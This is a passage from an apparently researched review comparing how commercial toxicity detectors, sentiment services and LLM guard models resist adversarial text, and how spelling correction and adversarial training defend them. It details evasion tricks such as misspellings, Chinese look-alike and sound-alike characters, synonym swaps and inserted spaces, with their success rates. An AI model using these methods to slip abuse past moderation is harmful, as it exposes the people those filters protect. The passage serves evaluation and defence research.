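In the transfer attacks, the success rates averaged over the three local models that Li and colleagues used to prepare the texts were 27% for fastText, 29% for IBM, 29% for Perspective, 44% for ParallelDots and 45% for Aylien. The correlation with accuracy is 0.5. Again, the three more accurate detectors had similar results, while attacks on the other two succeeded much more often.

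Success rates also don't measure how much text the attacker had to change. In comments averaging 55 words, TextBugger altered about three words on Perspective, two on ParallelDots and 18, nearly a third, on Aylien. If the Aylien figure is correct, its detector was much harder to fool than the attack's 68.4% success rate suggests. Ranking the detectors by the share of words altered instead of by success rate lowers the correlation with accuracy to 0.1.

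### Who trained the detectors

Only three of the five detectors came ready-made from a vendor. Li and colleagues trained the other two, the IBM classifier and fastText, on 80% of the Kaggle comments and tested them on the rest. A customer who trained the same software on different data could have got different accuracy and robustness.

Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, supplied the competition's data and may have trained Perspective on some of the same comments. If so, the 98.7% accuracy partly reflects comments in its training data. The size of Perspective's lead is therefore doubtful, although its accuracy would have to fall by more than 13 points to change its rank.

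The three detectors that did better on both measures are the same three that had trained, or may have trained, on comments from this source. That training could explain both results. A detector trained on Wikipedia comments would probably give Wikipedia insults higher toxicity scores, so an attack would have to lower the scores further. The correlation would then be weak evidence about comments from a game or a newspaper site, which none of the detectors had trained on.

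Excluding the two detectors that Li and colleagues trained, the remaining three (Perspective, Aylien and ParallelDots) rank in the same order by accuracy and by resistance, under both TextBugger and DeepWordBug. But two rankings of three services will either match or be exact opposites one time in three by chance.

The services have also changed since 2018. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problems in the next version. In 2022, Ye and colleagues found higher Perspective scores for a few older attack examples. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen newer moderation systems in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*.

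### Ten services that classify film reviews

Li and colleagues attacked ten sentiment services with the same two programs. This is only indirect evidence about moderation, because deciding whether a review is positive is a different task from detecting abuse, but it covers twice as many services as the toxicity test. They used two sets of reviews, one from the film website IMDB that averaged 216 words and one, known as MR, of short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes that averaged 32 words.

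| Service | IMDB accuracy | IMDB TextBugger success | MR accuracy | MR TextBugger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 86.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 84.0% | 98.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100.0% | 67.5% | 96.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100.0% | 73.9% | 95.7% |
| Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% | 65.5% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0% | 54.5% | 91.7% |
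| TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3% | 72.3% | 90.2% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0% | 65.3% | 94.1% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2% | 77.6% | 87.0% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7% | 72.0% | 94.8% |

When the services are ranked in the same way, the correlation between accuracy and resistance to TextBugger is −0.03 on IMDB and about 0.3 on MR. On IMDB, Microsoft and IBM tied for the highest accuracy, yet TextBugger fooled Microsoft's service every time and IBM's 97.1% of the time. Neither correlation is close to statistical significance. With so few services, a single service can also change the result a lot, and dropping IBM from the MR results would raise the correlation to 0.63.

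The link is stronger under DeepWordBug, with correlations of 0.65 on IMDB and 0.6 on MR. With ten services, the IMDB correlation is right at the customary 5% significance threshold. Accuracy may therefore predict resistance to a clumsy attack better than resistance to a careful one. But TextBugger succeeded at least 90% of the time against seven of the ten services on each set of reviews. When most results are that close to the maximum, small differences decide the ranks and could hide a real relationship.

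Resistance also varied with the type of text. Mashape was the most resistant service on IMDB but seventh on MR. Across all ten services, the correlation between resistance on the two sets is about 0.5, so even a direct robustness test on long reviews would not have reliably predicted robustness on short ones.

### Models trained on the same data

Li and colleagues also attacked three models that they had trained themselves. Unlike the commercial services, these models were all trained on the same data. One used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted evidence from a text's features, and the other two were neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. The attack program had access to the models' internal workings, which is why success rates were higher than for most of the toxicity services.

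On the Kaggle comments, the LSTM was more accurate than logistic regression (90.7% against 88.5%), but the attack succeeded against it more often (94.8% against 92.3%). The CNN was the most accurate (93.5%) and the most robust, with an attack success rate of 82.5%. On both sets of film reviews, the models ranked in the same order for accuracy and robustness, with the LSTM first and logistic regression last. Among these models, higher accuracy therefore tended to go with greater robustness, though the one exception was on the only toxicity data.

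Gao and colleagues attacked an LSTM that reads whole words and a CNN that reads individual characters, both about 98.5% accurate at sorting encyclopedia entries by subject. They used the same version of their program, DeepWordBug, on both models and allowed it up to 30 single-character edits per text. The LSTM's accuracy fell to 28.8% and the CNN's to 74.9%. Changing one letter can make a word unknown to a word-based model, while a character-based model still processes the remaining letters.

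On news articles, however, the character-based CNN did slightly worse under that attack than the LSTM (30.8% against 36.1%), although both had started at about 90%. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) suggests one reason that reading characters may not help. Most misspellings of a word produce the same "unknown" input for a word-based model, but each produces a different input for a model that reads characters or word fragments, giving an attacker more to try.

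### Correcting the spelling first

Li and colleagues also tried checking the text's spelling before passing it to the five detectors, using a Microsoft spelling checker that takes the surrounding words into account.

| Detector | TextBugger success | After spelling check | DeepWordBug success | After spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| IBM | 61.8% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
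| fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 13.9% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% | 53.1% | 30.4% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% | 79.3% | 35.1% |

The spelling checker reduced TextBugger's success rate by about three-quarters on IBM, half on fastText and ParallelDots, and two-fifths on Perspective and Aylien. TextBugger succeeded on 29.0% of the texts against fastText with the checker, less than half its success rate against Perspective without one. The checker affected the attack's success far more than a 14-point difference in accuracy did.

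That comparison has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues report no accuracy or false positive rate with the checker in place, so it may have caused mistakes on clean comments. They also made the altered texts without the checker and applied it afterwards. An attacker who submits comments to a platform that uses one would see which changes survive and make more of those. The checker undid fewer than 10% of the replacements of one word by another, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could rely on these more heavily. (They also tried adversarial training, on their own models.)

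Gao and colleagues found that an attacker can easily get around a spelling corrector by changing the type of misspelling. They put an automatic corrector in front of an LSTM that sorted news articles into four subjects. The LSTM was 88.5% accurate on clean text and 12 to 15% accurate under attack. The corrector raised accuracy to 82.1% when the attack inserted one letter into each chosen word, but only to 33.7% when it deleted two letters from each, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

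Spelling correctors have to recover the right word, which is difficult when a misspelling resembles several. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, used 2,380 comments that Perspective had scored above 0.5. Misspelling one word per comment lowered the predicted toxicity by 32%. Their corrector lists the valid words closest in spelling and picks the one whose meaning best fits the neighbouring words. It restored 84.0% of the altered words. Three general-purpose correctors, one of which changed a misspelling of "hate" to "ate", restored 71.3%, 47.6% and 32.3%.

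A corrector based on Google Search scored lowest on the misspellings that Gong and colleagues generated by program, but a Google-based corrector did best on the human-written misspellings in Ye and colleagues' later test. A corrector's result on one collection of misspellings evidently does not reliably predict its result on another.

Later work trained neural networks to correct misspellings. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings* describes a model that predicts each intended word from the whole misspelled sentence, and *NeuSpell* (2020) reports that its corrector did better in most cases. These results are for film reviews under attack, so they don't show how well such correctors recover insults and slang.

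Simpler clean-up rules can still help modern classifiers. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with a clean-up step that replaces look-alike letters, closes up spaced-out words and collapses repeated characters. The paper reports macro F1, a score that reflects both missed detections and false alarms, averaged over the categories of harmful content. Six kinds of disguise lowered the score from 0.496 to 0.405, and the clean-up step recovered 6.9 of the roughly 9 points lost. The paper cautions that this shows protection against disguises its developers could generate themselves, not against an attacker who adapts.

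Telling a large language model to ignore misspellings seems to be no substitute for correcting them. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of offensive language in Danish, found that an instruction to ignore misspellings, slang and odd punctuation made classification worse in six of eight cases. The study used ordinary social media posts, though, and the instruction might work better on deliberately disguised words.

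Spelling correction cannot stop an attack that uses only correctly spelled words. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) describes such an attack, which replaces words with near-synonyms and needs only the classifier's label, not its score. In one case, changing "beautiful" to "resplendent" switched a review's label from positive to negative. On short film reviews, the attack lowered the accuracy of Google's sentiment service from 76.4% to 16.6%, a success rate of 78% among reviews the service had classified correctly before the attack. TextBugger, which uses scores, had reached a success rate of 86.9% on the same service and type of review.

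Synonyms may be less useful for disguising abuse, because many synonyms of an insult are also insults. In TextBugger's attacks on the toxicity detectors, replacing a single character was the most common of the five changes and replacing a whole word was the least common. A spelling checker is therefore probably more useful for protecting a toxicity detector than a sentiment service, at least until attackers start testing their comments against the checker.

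## Google, Baidu, Huawei and other services tested with disguises that users write

TextBugger searches for the change that lowers a detector's score most, whereas people trying to get an insult past a filter mostly use tricks they have seen work. Two studies collected messages disguised with such tricks from real platforms, sorted the disguises into types and tested commercial services with them, much as Ye and colleagues did in English with NoisyHate. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020), led by the same researcher as the TextBugger study, covers mainly Chinese, and *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covers both Chinese and English.

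### Why Chinese is easy to disguise

Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, and many look or sound alike, so writers can swap one for another. For example, 日 ("sun") is nearly identical to 曰 ("say"). Writers can also split a character into its parts, so that 好 ("good") becomes 女子 ("woman"), or spell a word in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters. A reader guesses the intended word from its shape, sound or context. A detector that has learned only what each character means has no information linking 日 to 曰.

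These disguises are also hard to correct. A dictionary check will find most misspelled English insults because they are not words. It works less well in Chinese, where the swapped character is also a real character and there are no spaces between words. When Li and colleagues ran text through a Chinese spelling corrector called Pycorrector before passing it to two toxicity models, both models' accuracy on clean abuse data fell by four points. The corrector had treated some real insults as spelling errors and replaced them.

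Newer language models have trouble with these disguises too. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested twelve of them on Chinese text with look-alike characters, and all tended to get worse at moderation. Disguising the offensive words worsened moderation more than disguising the words around them.

### Four Chinese services under attack

Li and colleagues gathered comments from Weibo, Taobao and other Chinese sites. They built two datasets, one for abuse and one for pornography, each with 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal comments, and left out any comment with a disguised word. Separately, they collected 4,000 toxic texts that users had disguised.

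They tested only their own models on the 4,000 user-written texts. For the commercial services, they adapted TextBugger to Chinese with six kinds of change, which covered more than 98% of the disguises in their collection. The disguises were therefore of the types that users write, but a program decided where to apply them using the services' confidence scores. It could make up to four changes per text.

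In the table, rank 1 is the highest accuracy or the lowest attack success rate.

| Service | Abuse: accuracy | Abuse: attack success | Pornography: accuracy | Pornography: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetEase Yidun | 80.5% (1) | 90.3% (3) | 82.3% (3) | 81.8% (2) |
| Alibaba GreenNet | 77.8% (2) | 86.8% (1) | 86.9% (2) | 88.4% (3) |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 76.3% (3) | 93.8% (4) | 89.2% (1) | 89.7% (4) |
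| Huawei Moderation | 70.4% (4) | 88.8% (2) | 71.0% (4) | 81.4% (1) |

All four companies had claimed that their services could handle look-alike and sound-alike characters. The attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time against each service, and it changed fewer than two words per text on average.

The rank correlation between accuracy and resistance is 0 for abuse and −1 for pornography, where the two orderings are exact opposites. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness is independent of accuracy, but four services are too few to establish this. With only four, the orderings would match or reverse exactly by chance one time in twelve.

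Some of the ranks also depend on small differences. If the attack used 2,000 texts per service, as it did for the study's own models, the 0.4-point gap between Huawei and NetEase on pornography could easily be chance, and so could the 1.3-point gap between Alibaba and Baidu. Huawei and NetEase, the two less accurate services, did better than the other two by at least 6.6 points. They still do better when the toxic texts that each service missed before the attack are counted. If each service's errors were split evenly between toxic and harmless texts, the evasion rates would be 85% for NetEase, 87% for Huawei, 90% for Alibaba and 91% for Baidu.

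The attack success rates may also partly reflect harmless texts that the program made look toxic. The validation and test data for each task contained only about 2,000 toxic texts, and no model classified all of them correctly, so a sample of 2,000 correctly classified texts must have included some harmless ones.

The accuracy of Alibaba's GreenNet calls for caution because the paper had several co-authors at Alibaba and GreenNet supplied the first labels for the comments. Native speakers then relabelled the comments. GreenNet scored only 77.8% on abuse, which suggests that the speakers often overruled it, but the process could still have favoured it.

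### A defence that left accuracy almost unchanged

The defence that the paper proposes is also called TextShield. It first runs the text through a translation model trained to turn disguised Chinese back into ordinary Chinese, using 2 million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task. The classifier then receives each character's meaning, a small picture of it and its pinyin. Even if the translation model misses a disguise, a look-alike should resemble the original character in the picture, and a sound-alike should match it in the pinyin.

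The results for abuse, with a CNN and an LSTM as the underlying classifiers, were:

| Model | Accuracy on clean text | User-disguised abuse detected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88% | 46–49% | 86.0% |
| CNN with TextShield | 88% | 90–93% | 21.9% |
| LSTM | 86% | 33–35% | 89.1% |
| LSTM with TextShield | 85% | 85–89% | 23.8% |

The ranges cover texts with different numbers of disguised words. The two CNNs in the first two rows differ in robustness despite having the same accuracy. The attack succeeded about four times as often on the unprotected one.

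The attack ran with the defence in place, so this was a harder test than TextBugger's test of a spelling checker. But the attacking program used the same six kinds of change that had produced the translation model's training sentences, and an attacker who used a different kind might do better. The user-written texts are better evidence in one respect, because no program wrote them, but nearly all of their disguises belonged to the same six kinds.

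The translation model repaired more than 60% of inserted characters but fewer than 20% of the sound-alike characters in abusive texts. Pinyin probably helped the classifier with the rest. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) later supported that idea, reporting that prompts based on pinyin helped language models recognise sound-alike disguises from a Chinese social media platform. It also found that asking the models to reason step by step could make detection worse.

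### Metamorphic testing

Testing software usually requires knowing the right answer for every input. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking whether the answers to two related inputs are consistent. Suppose a service flags "Buy cheap watches here" as an advertisement, and a tester resubmits the message with a space inside "watches". The message is still an advertisement, so the service has made an error if it doesn't flag it. The tester can detect this error without anyone labeling the second message. The same reasoning works for ordinary rewordings that are not meant as disguises.

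To find realistic disguises, Wang and colleagues had three annotators read 2,000 messages from English and Chinese sources. The annotators judged 1,476 to be toxic and 121 of those to be deliberately disguised. The most common disguise, found in 36% of the 121 messages, was to replace a word with one that sounds similar. Wang and colleagues sorted the disguises into eleven types and wrote a program to apply them. Some types are based on very few examples, and one appeared in only a single message (0.8%).

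They then tested Google's Perspective in English and the Baidu and Huawei services in Chinese. Each service first scored the unaltered toxic texts, and the program disguised only those that the service had flagged. The error-finding rate is the share of disguised texts that the service then passed as harmless. The table shows some of the results for abuse.

| | Google (English) | Baidu (Chinese) | Huawei (Chinese) |
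|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts flagged | 80.0% | 65.0% | 39.5% |
| **Error-finding rate, by disguise** | | | |
| Look-alike character | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Sound-alike word | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Abbreviation | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Word in another language | 57.7% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Symbol inserted | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Space inserted | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless sentence added | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

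Google's highest rate was the 83.9% shown here. Baidu and Huawei had their highest rates on abbreviations in malicious advertisements, 52.2% and 82.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 51% for Baidu.)

Inserting symbols or spaces almost never got toxic text past the Chinese services. Wang and colleagues point to a Baidu patent for removing unusual characters before classification, which would explain why these disguises had success rates of zero against Baidu. Perspective missed more than half of the English texts with these two disguises, although by 2022 it caught the best-known example of an insult with a dot inserted. This fits the suspicion that Jigsaw's fixes covered particular spellings better than whole types of disguise.

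Google's results in the table aren't comparable with the other two services' because its tests used different texts in a different language. The tests of Baidu and Huawei started from the same texts. On abuse, Baidu flagged more of the unaltered texts and had a lower error-finding rate for most disguises, so better detection went with greater robustness. On malicious advertisements, Baidu again did better on most disguises, even though the two services flagged almost the same share of unaltered messages (28.0% for Baidu and 28.8% for Huawei). For sound-alike words, for instance, Baidu's error-finding rate was 48.9% and Huawei's was 75.7%.

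Li and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for robustness. In their test, Baidu was again more accurate than Huawei on abuse, but the attack succeeded more often against Baidu (93.8% compared with 88.8%). The two studies used different texts, and the services may have changed between them. The type of test probably also matters. Baidu may have handled most fixed disguises well but still had weaknesses that a program could find by searching, just as IBM's classifier resisted DeepWordBug but not TextBugger.

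### Why an error-finding rate is not an attack success rate

An attack success rate is measured per text, and the attacker can keep trying versions of a text until one gets through. An error-finding rate is measured per test case, which is a single attempt made without looking at the service's scores. TextBugger needed 33 to 51 queries per text on the four Chinese services, while metamorphic testing needs one per disguised version.

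An error-finding rate of 20% is compatible with an attack success rate anywhere from 20% to 100%. Suppose a tester applies ten disguises to each of 100 flagged texts, and the service misses 200 of the 1,000 disguised versions. If the misses all come from the same 20 texts, an attacker who tries all ten disguises gets 20 texts past the service. If every text has two disguises that work, the attacker gets all 100 past it.

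Baidu's 38.0% for abuse in another language is thus closer to a minimum. If each disguise started from the same flagged texts, somebody who tried all of them would have succeeded at least that often, and probably much more often. The 38.0% and the 93.8% from 2020 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Baidu's service improved enormously.

The error-finding rate also depends on the tester's settings. For each toxic dataset, the program disguised only words from a list of 20 typical ones. Lengthening the list raised the rate until the list reached about 40 words, and disguising only half of the listed words in each text lowered it.

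The method also assumes that a disguised text keeps its meaning. Wang and colleagues asked two annotators to rate 1,100 disguised texts from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. These averages are reassuring, but they don't show how many texts had stopped being toxic.

### Retraining on the errors

Wang and colleagues couldn't retrain the commercial services, so they tried adversarial training on a model of their own, a version of BERT trained on English tweets. They took 300 disguised texts that had fooled it, labelled them toxic and added them to the training data. The error-finding rates for the various disguises ranged from 12.0% to 81.4% before retraining and from 0 to 5.9% afterwards. Accuracy on the original test set fell slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

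Robustness to these disguises improved a great deal while accuracy stayed the same, as it had with TextShield. But the same program made the disguises for training and for testing. Also, all 300 added texts were both disguised and toxic, so the model may have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of toxicity. The original test set wouldn't reveal this, so checking for it would require a set of harmless messages with the same disguises.

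### Newer tests of some of these services

Two studies from 2026 tested Baidu again, along with services from Tencent and others, though neither repeated the earlier experiments. The "attack success rate" in *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is an evasion rate, the share of all toxic texts that a detector marks safe. Baidu's service missed 74.7% to 90.2% of the toxic posts in four general Chinese collections. It missed 88.1% in a fifth collection of disguised text, taken from *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025). Qwen3-8B, a small language model that anyone can download, missed 31.9% of that fifth collection.

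The collections contain different posts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of disguise. Kang and colleagues came closer to isolating it when they used a language model to write indirect insults and then disguised them. Baidu missed 90.1% of these insults before the disguise and 91.2% after it, while Tencent missed 90.3% before and 91.8% after. These small increases don't make the services robust, because both already missed about 90% of the insults before they were disguised.

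Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, tested correctly spelled words that have acquired a second, toxic meaning, such as "Android" for people whom the speaker considers low-class. The study reports detection rates for sentences with these words, and readers can calculate the rates for ordinary toxic text from its accuracy and F1 scores.

| Service | Ordinary toxic text detected | Toxic text with new terms detected |
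|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 43% | 5.9% |
| Tencent | 39% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba, comment service | 32% | 21.2% |
| Alibaba, user-content service | 22% | 26.3% |
| Baidu | 0% | 0.0% |

(For Alibaba's user-content service, the printed accuracy of 49.45% is impossible given the F1 scores, which imply about 65%. The 22% comes from the F1 scores.)

Leaving Baidu aside, the order is exactly reversed. Familiarity with Chinese slang might explain the reversal, but differences in over-flagging don't, because none of the four services flagged more than 4 of the 204 harmless ordinary texts. This comparison differs from an attack, though, because the sentences with new terms aren't altered versions of the ordinary ones, and Cui and colleagues drew the new-term sentences from examples written by a language model.

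Baidu's service flagged nothing in either set, so its 55.4% accuracy on ordinary text equals the share of harmless texts in that set. This may be due to how the testers configured it, since it caught about a quarter of the toxic posts in one of the collections that Kang and colleagues used. Nobody appears to have published a comparable retest of Huawei's or NetEase's service in 2025 or 2026.

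## Toxicity detectors tested with a shared set of altered texts: TaeBench

Detectors are easier to compare when they are all tested on the same altered texts. Zhu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built TaeBench for this purpose. It is a public collection of 264,672 altered English texts that a tester can send to any detector without running an attack. This saves a lot of time, since running 20 attack recipes on the toxic comments took about 30 hours for a single model.

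Zhu and colleagues made the texts by attacking three models. They trained two on comments released by Jigsaw and the third on Offensive Tweet, a collection of tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The 25 attack recipes vary in the changes they make and in how much a text may differ from the original. Together the recipes produced 936,742 altered texts, each of which fooled the model under attack.

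### ToxicTrap

Two thirds of these texts came from 20 versions of ToxicTrap, an attack that Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. Like TextBugger, it finds the words that most affect the toxicity score, then misspells or replaces them until the model classifies the text as harmless. If a model gives separate labels for types of toxicity such as insults and threats, the attack succeeds only when it removes every toxic label.

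One target was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on 1.48 million Jigsaw comments. The test set had about 185,000 comments, of which 8,909 were toxic. The model caught 59.8% of the toxic ones, and the ToxicTrap attack then got 99.3% of those past it. On average, the attack took 48 queries per comment and changed about 7% of the words.

Bespalov and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy, but it works out to about 97% from their other figures. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 95.2% on the same comments. The model was accurate mostly because it left harmless comments unflagged, so its accuracy didn't show that almost every insult it caught could be disguised to get past it.

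A BERT model trained on Offensive Tweet caught 96.6% of the toxic tweets, and the attack succeeded on 72.2% of them. It did better on both measures, but the two tests aren't comparable because about four fifths of the tweets were toxic and an attack has fewer words to change in a tweet.

### Altered texts that are no longer toxic

Zhu and colleagues filtered their raw texts in four steps. Annotators judged random samples of 200 texts from each stage.

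| Stage | Texts remaining | Still toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw texts | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Non-toxic texts removed (TaeBench) | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

Only the last step noticeably raised the share of toxic texts. It kept texts that two models both classified as toxic. One was Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model that was 76% accurate at this task, and the other was a classifier trained on human-labelled altered texts.

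That step also removed many texts that were still toxic. Based on the annotators' percentages, there were about 353,000 toxic texts before it and 249,000 after it, so it removed roughly 104,000 toxic texts along with 33,000 non-toxic ones. The samples were small, so these numbers are rough, but toxic texts almost certainly made up more than half of what was removed. At least one of the two models had failed to recognise each of them as toxic, so other detectors might have struggled with them too. TaeBench is therefore probably an easier test than a collection filtered by people would be.

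All 936,742 raw texts counted as successful attacks, but about one in nine was not toxic. If the same proportion applied to ToxicTrap's attack on DistilBERT, about 88% of the detected comments would have evaded detection while still toxic, not 99%. The real figure could be higher, because an attacker who noticed that a change had removed the insult could try another change. Some of the non-toxic texts may also have come from comments that the annotators wouldn't have called toxic even before they were altered. Zhu and colleagues report no human check of the unaltered comments.

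Replacing whole words is the most likely cause of invalid texts. Some recipes take replacements from a language model, which produces words that fit the sentence whether or not they mean the same thing as the original. In one of Bespalov and colleagues' examples, this replaced an insult about somebody's intelligence with "child".

Research on other kinds of text has found higher rates of invalid examples. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The participants gave 88.78% of the unaltered reviews their original label, but only 71.86% of the altered ones. The rate for altered reviews was 85.9% with TextFooler and 74.8% with PWWS, two attacks that Zhu and colleagues also used.

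Stricter limits on how an attack can change a text can eliminate most of its successes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered reviews kept their meaning. They then tightened the similarity limits in the TextFooler attack to match these judgments and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

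In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate that 96 to 99% of the successful attacks by four programs don't preserve meaning. They asked people to rate individual word changes and counted an attack as valid only if every change in it passed. For TextFooler, 24% of the changes passed when people saw them in context. If each change passes independently, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance (0.24³) of being valid.

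This standard is too strict for moderation, where an altered text only has to remain toxic. One valid example in TaeBench replaces "imbecile" with "knucklehead", which arguably changes the meaning a little, but the comment is still an insult. The estimate also assumes that changes to the same text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but argue that the error inflates their estimate of valid attacks.

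People also have trouble replacing words without changing a text's sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who replaced words fooled a sentiment classifier in about half of cases. Independent readers thought only 58% of these successful rewrites kept the original sentiment.

An unchecked success rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the attack achieved, at least when the attack replaces whole words. Misspellings are less of a problem because readers can usually recover the original word.

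### Detoxify and OpenAI change places

Zhu and colleagues ran the test portion of TaeBench through four detectors: OpenAI's moderation API, using text-moderation-007, which now has a newer successor; Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier from Unitary; Llama Guard, a model built to screen chatbot conversations; and NeMo Guardrails. For every detector except NeMo, they also report miss rates on the seeds, the unaltered toxic texts in the datasets the attacks drew on.

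| Detector | Jigsaw seeds missed | Altered Jigsaw texts missed | Tweet seeds missed | Altered tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 24.10% | 21.68% | 24.86% | 36.41% |
| Detoxify | 9.14% | 36.20% | 17.84% | 36.13% |
| Llama Guard | 43.83% | 77.22% | 26.78% | 67.37% |

Detoxify missed far fewer toxic comments than OpenAI's service on the Jigsaw seeds, but far more on the altered Jigsaw texts. A buyer who compared these two only on the seeds would have chosen the worse one for altered Jigsaw texts. On the tweets, Detoxify led OpenAI's service by seven points on the seeds and tied with it on the altered texts. Llama Guard came last in all four columns.

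These figures are miss rates, not accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues don't report false positives on the unaltered harmless texts. Only about 5% of the Jigsaw test comments are toxic, so Llama Guard's misses would lower its accuracy by only 2.1 points and Detoxify's by 0.4. A small difference in false positives could change which of the three detectors is most accurate. The reversal shows only that a better detection rate on unaltered text doesn't guarantee a better one on altered text.

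The comparison is also imperfect because the seeds and the altered texts don't match one to one. A recipe can attack only a comment that the local model detected. The DistilBERT model in the ToxicTrap study, which had the same design and amount of training data as one of these local models, detected only 60% of the toxic comments. The altered texts therefore come from the more recognisable insults, with several from some comments and none from others, while the seed miss rates cover all the toxic comments.

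This probably explains why OpenAI's miss rate fell from 24.10% to 21.68%, since disguising insults is unlikely to have made them easier to detect. Suppose OpenAI's service missed 10% of the comments that the local model caught and 45% of the rest. Its overall miss rate on the seeds would be 24%, but the right baseline for the altered texts would be 10%, so the alterations would have more than doubled the miss rate. The same mismatch probably makes the alterations look less effective against Detoxify and Llama Guard than they were. TaeBench records the seed behind each altered text, so a tester could settle this by scoring only the matching seeds.

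### Did Detoxify lose because of its training data?

Detoxify's large loss on the Jigsaw texts may be partly because it was trained on similar comments and so resembles the local models that the texts were made to fool.

The Jigsaw data used for TaeBench probably consists, at least in large part, of comments from a later Jigsaw collection, Civil Comments, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as Wikipedia discussion comments. Their data has 1.48 million training comments, while the Wikipedia competition data that Gil and colleagues used had about 160,000. Civil Comments has 1.8 million, according to *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*. It also includes the categories "identity attack" and "sexual explicit", which Bespalov and colleagues list for their version of the Jigsaw data.

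Detoxify's developers used the same collection. Hanu and Thewlis state in *Detoxify* that they trained the tested version, "unbiased", on data from Jigsaw's first two competitions, the Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments. (An older model card by Hanu, *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists only Civil Comments.) If Zhu and colleagues took their test comments from the competition's training data, Detoxify's training data may have included many of the seeds. Its 9.14% miss rate on clean text would then be artificially low, which would partly explain the reversal.

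The tweets offer a rough test of this explanation. Neither page lists Offensive Tweet among Detoxify's training data, so if shared training data hurt Detoxify on Jigsaw, it should have less of a disadvantage on the tweets. From the seeds to the altered texts, Detoxify's miss rate rose by 27 points on Jigsaw and 18 on the tweets, while OpenAI's fell by 2 points on Jigsaw and rose by 12 on the tweets. The gap between the two changes was about 29 points on Jigsaw and 7 on the tweets, which is consistent with the explanation.

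Consistent with this, a DistilBERT model that Zhu and colleagues trained only on Jigsaw comments, and that closely resembled their local models, missed 75% of the altered Jigsaw texts, about twice Detoxify's rate.

Llama Guard fits this explanation less well. Its developers built it for chatbot conversations, not website comments, yet its miss rate rose by 33 points on Jigsaw and 41 on the tweets. Sharing training data with the local models may have caused much of the reversal between Detoxify and OpenAI, but it evidently can't explain all the losses. Attacking each detector directly would separate the two possibilities better, because no detector would then face texts made to fool another model.

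### False alarms on altered harmless text

NeMo Guardrails had the lowest miss rates of the four detectors, at 8.94% of the altered Jigsaw texts and 7.31% of the altered tweets. About 6% of TaeBench isn't toxic, so even a perfect detector would appear to miss about 6% of the texts. NeMo's real miss rate on the Jigsaw texts could be anywhere from 3.3%, if it let through all the non-toxic texts, to 9.5%, if it flagged them all. The same correction gives Llama Guard a range of 76% to 82%, so the non-toxic texts make little difference when assessing a weak detector.

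To measure false alarms, Zhu and colleagues reversed the attacks, altering harmless texts until a local model classified them as toxic. The table shows the results for Jigsaw comments. The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of toxic texts flagged and the share of harmless texts let through. It is calculated here from the two error rates, and guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
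|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21.68% | 33.40% | 72.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.94% | 60.30% | 65.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.22% | 3.49% | 59.6% |
| Detoxify | 36.20% | 81.27% | 41.3% |

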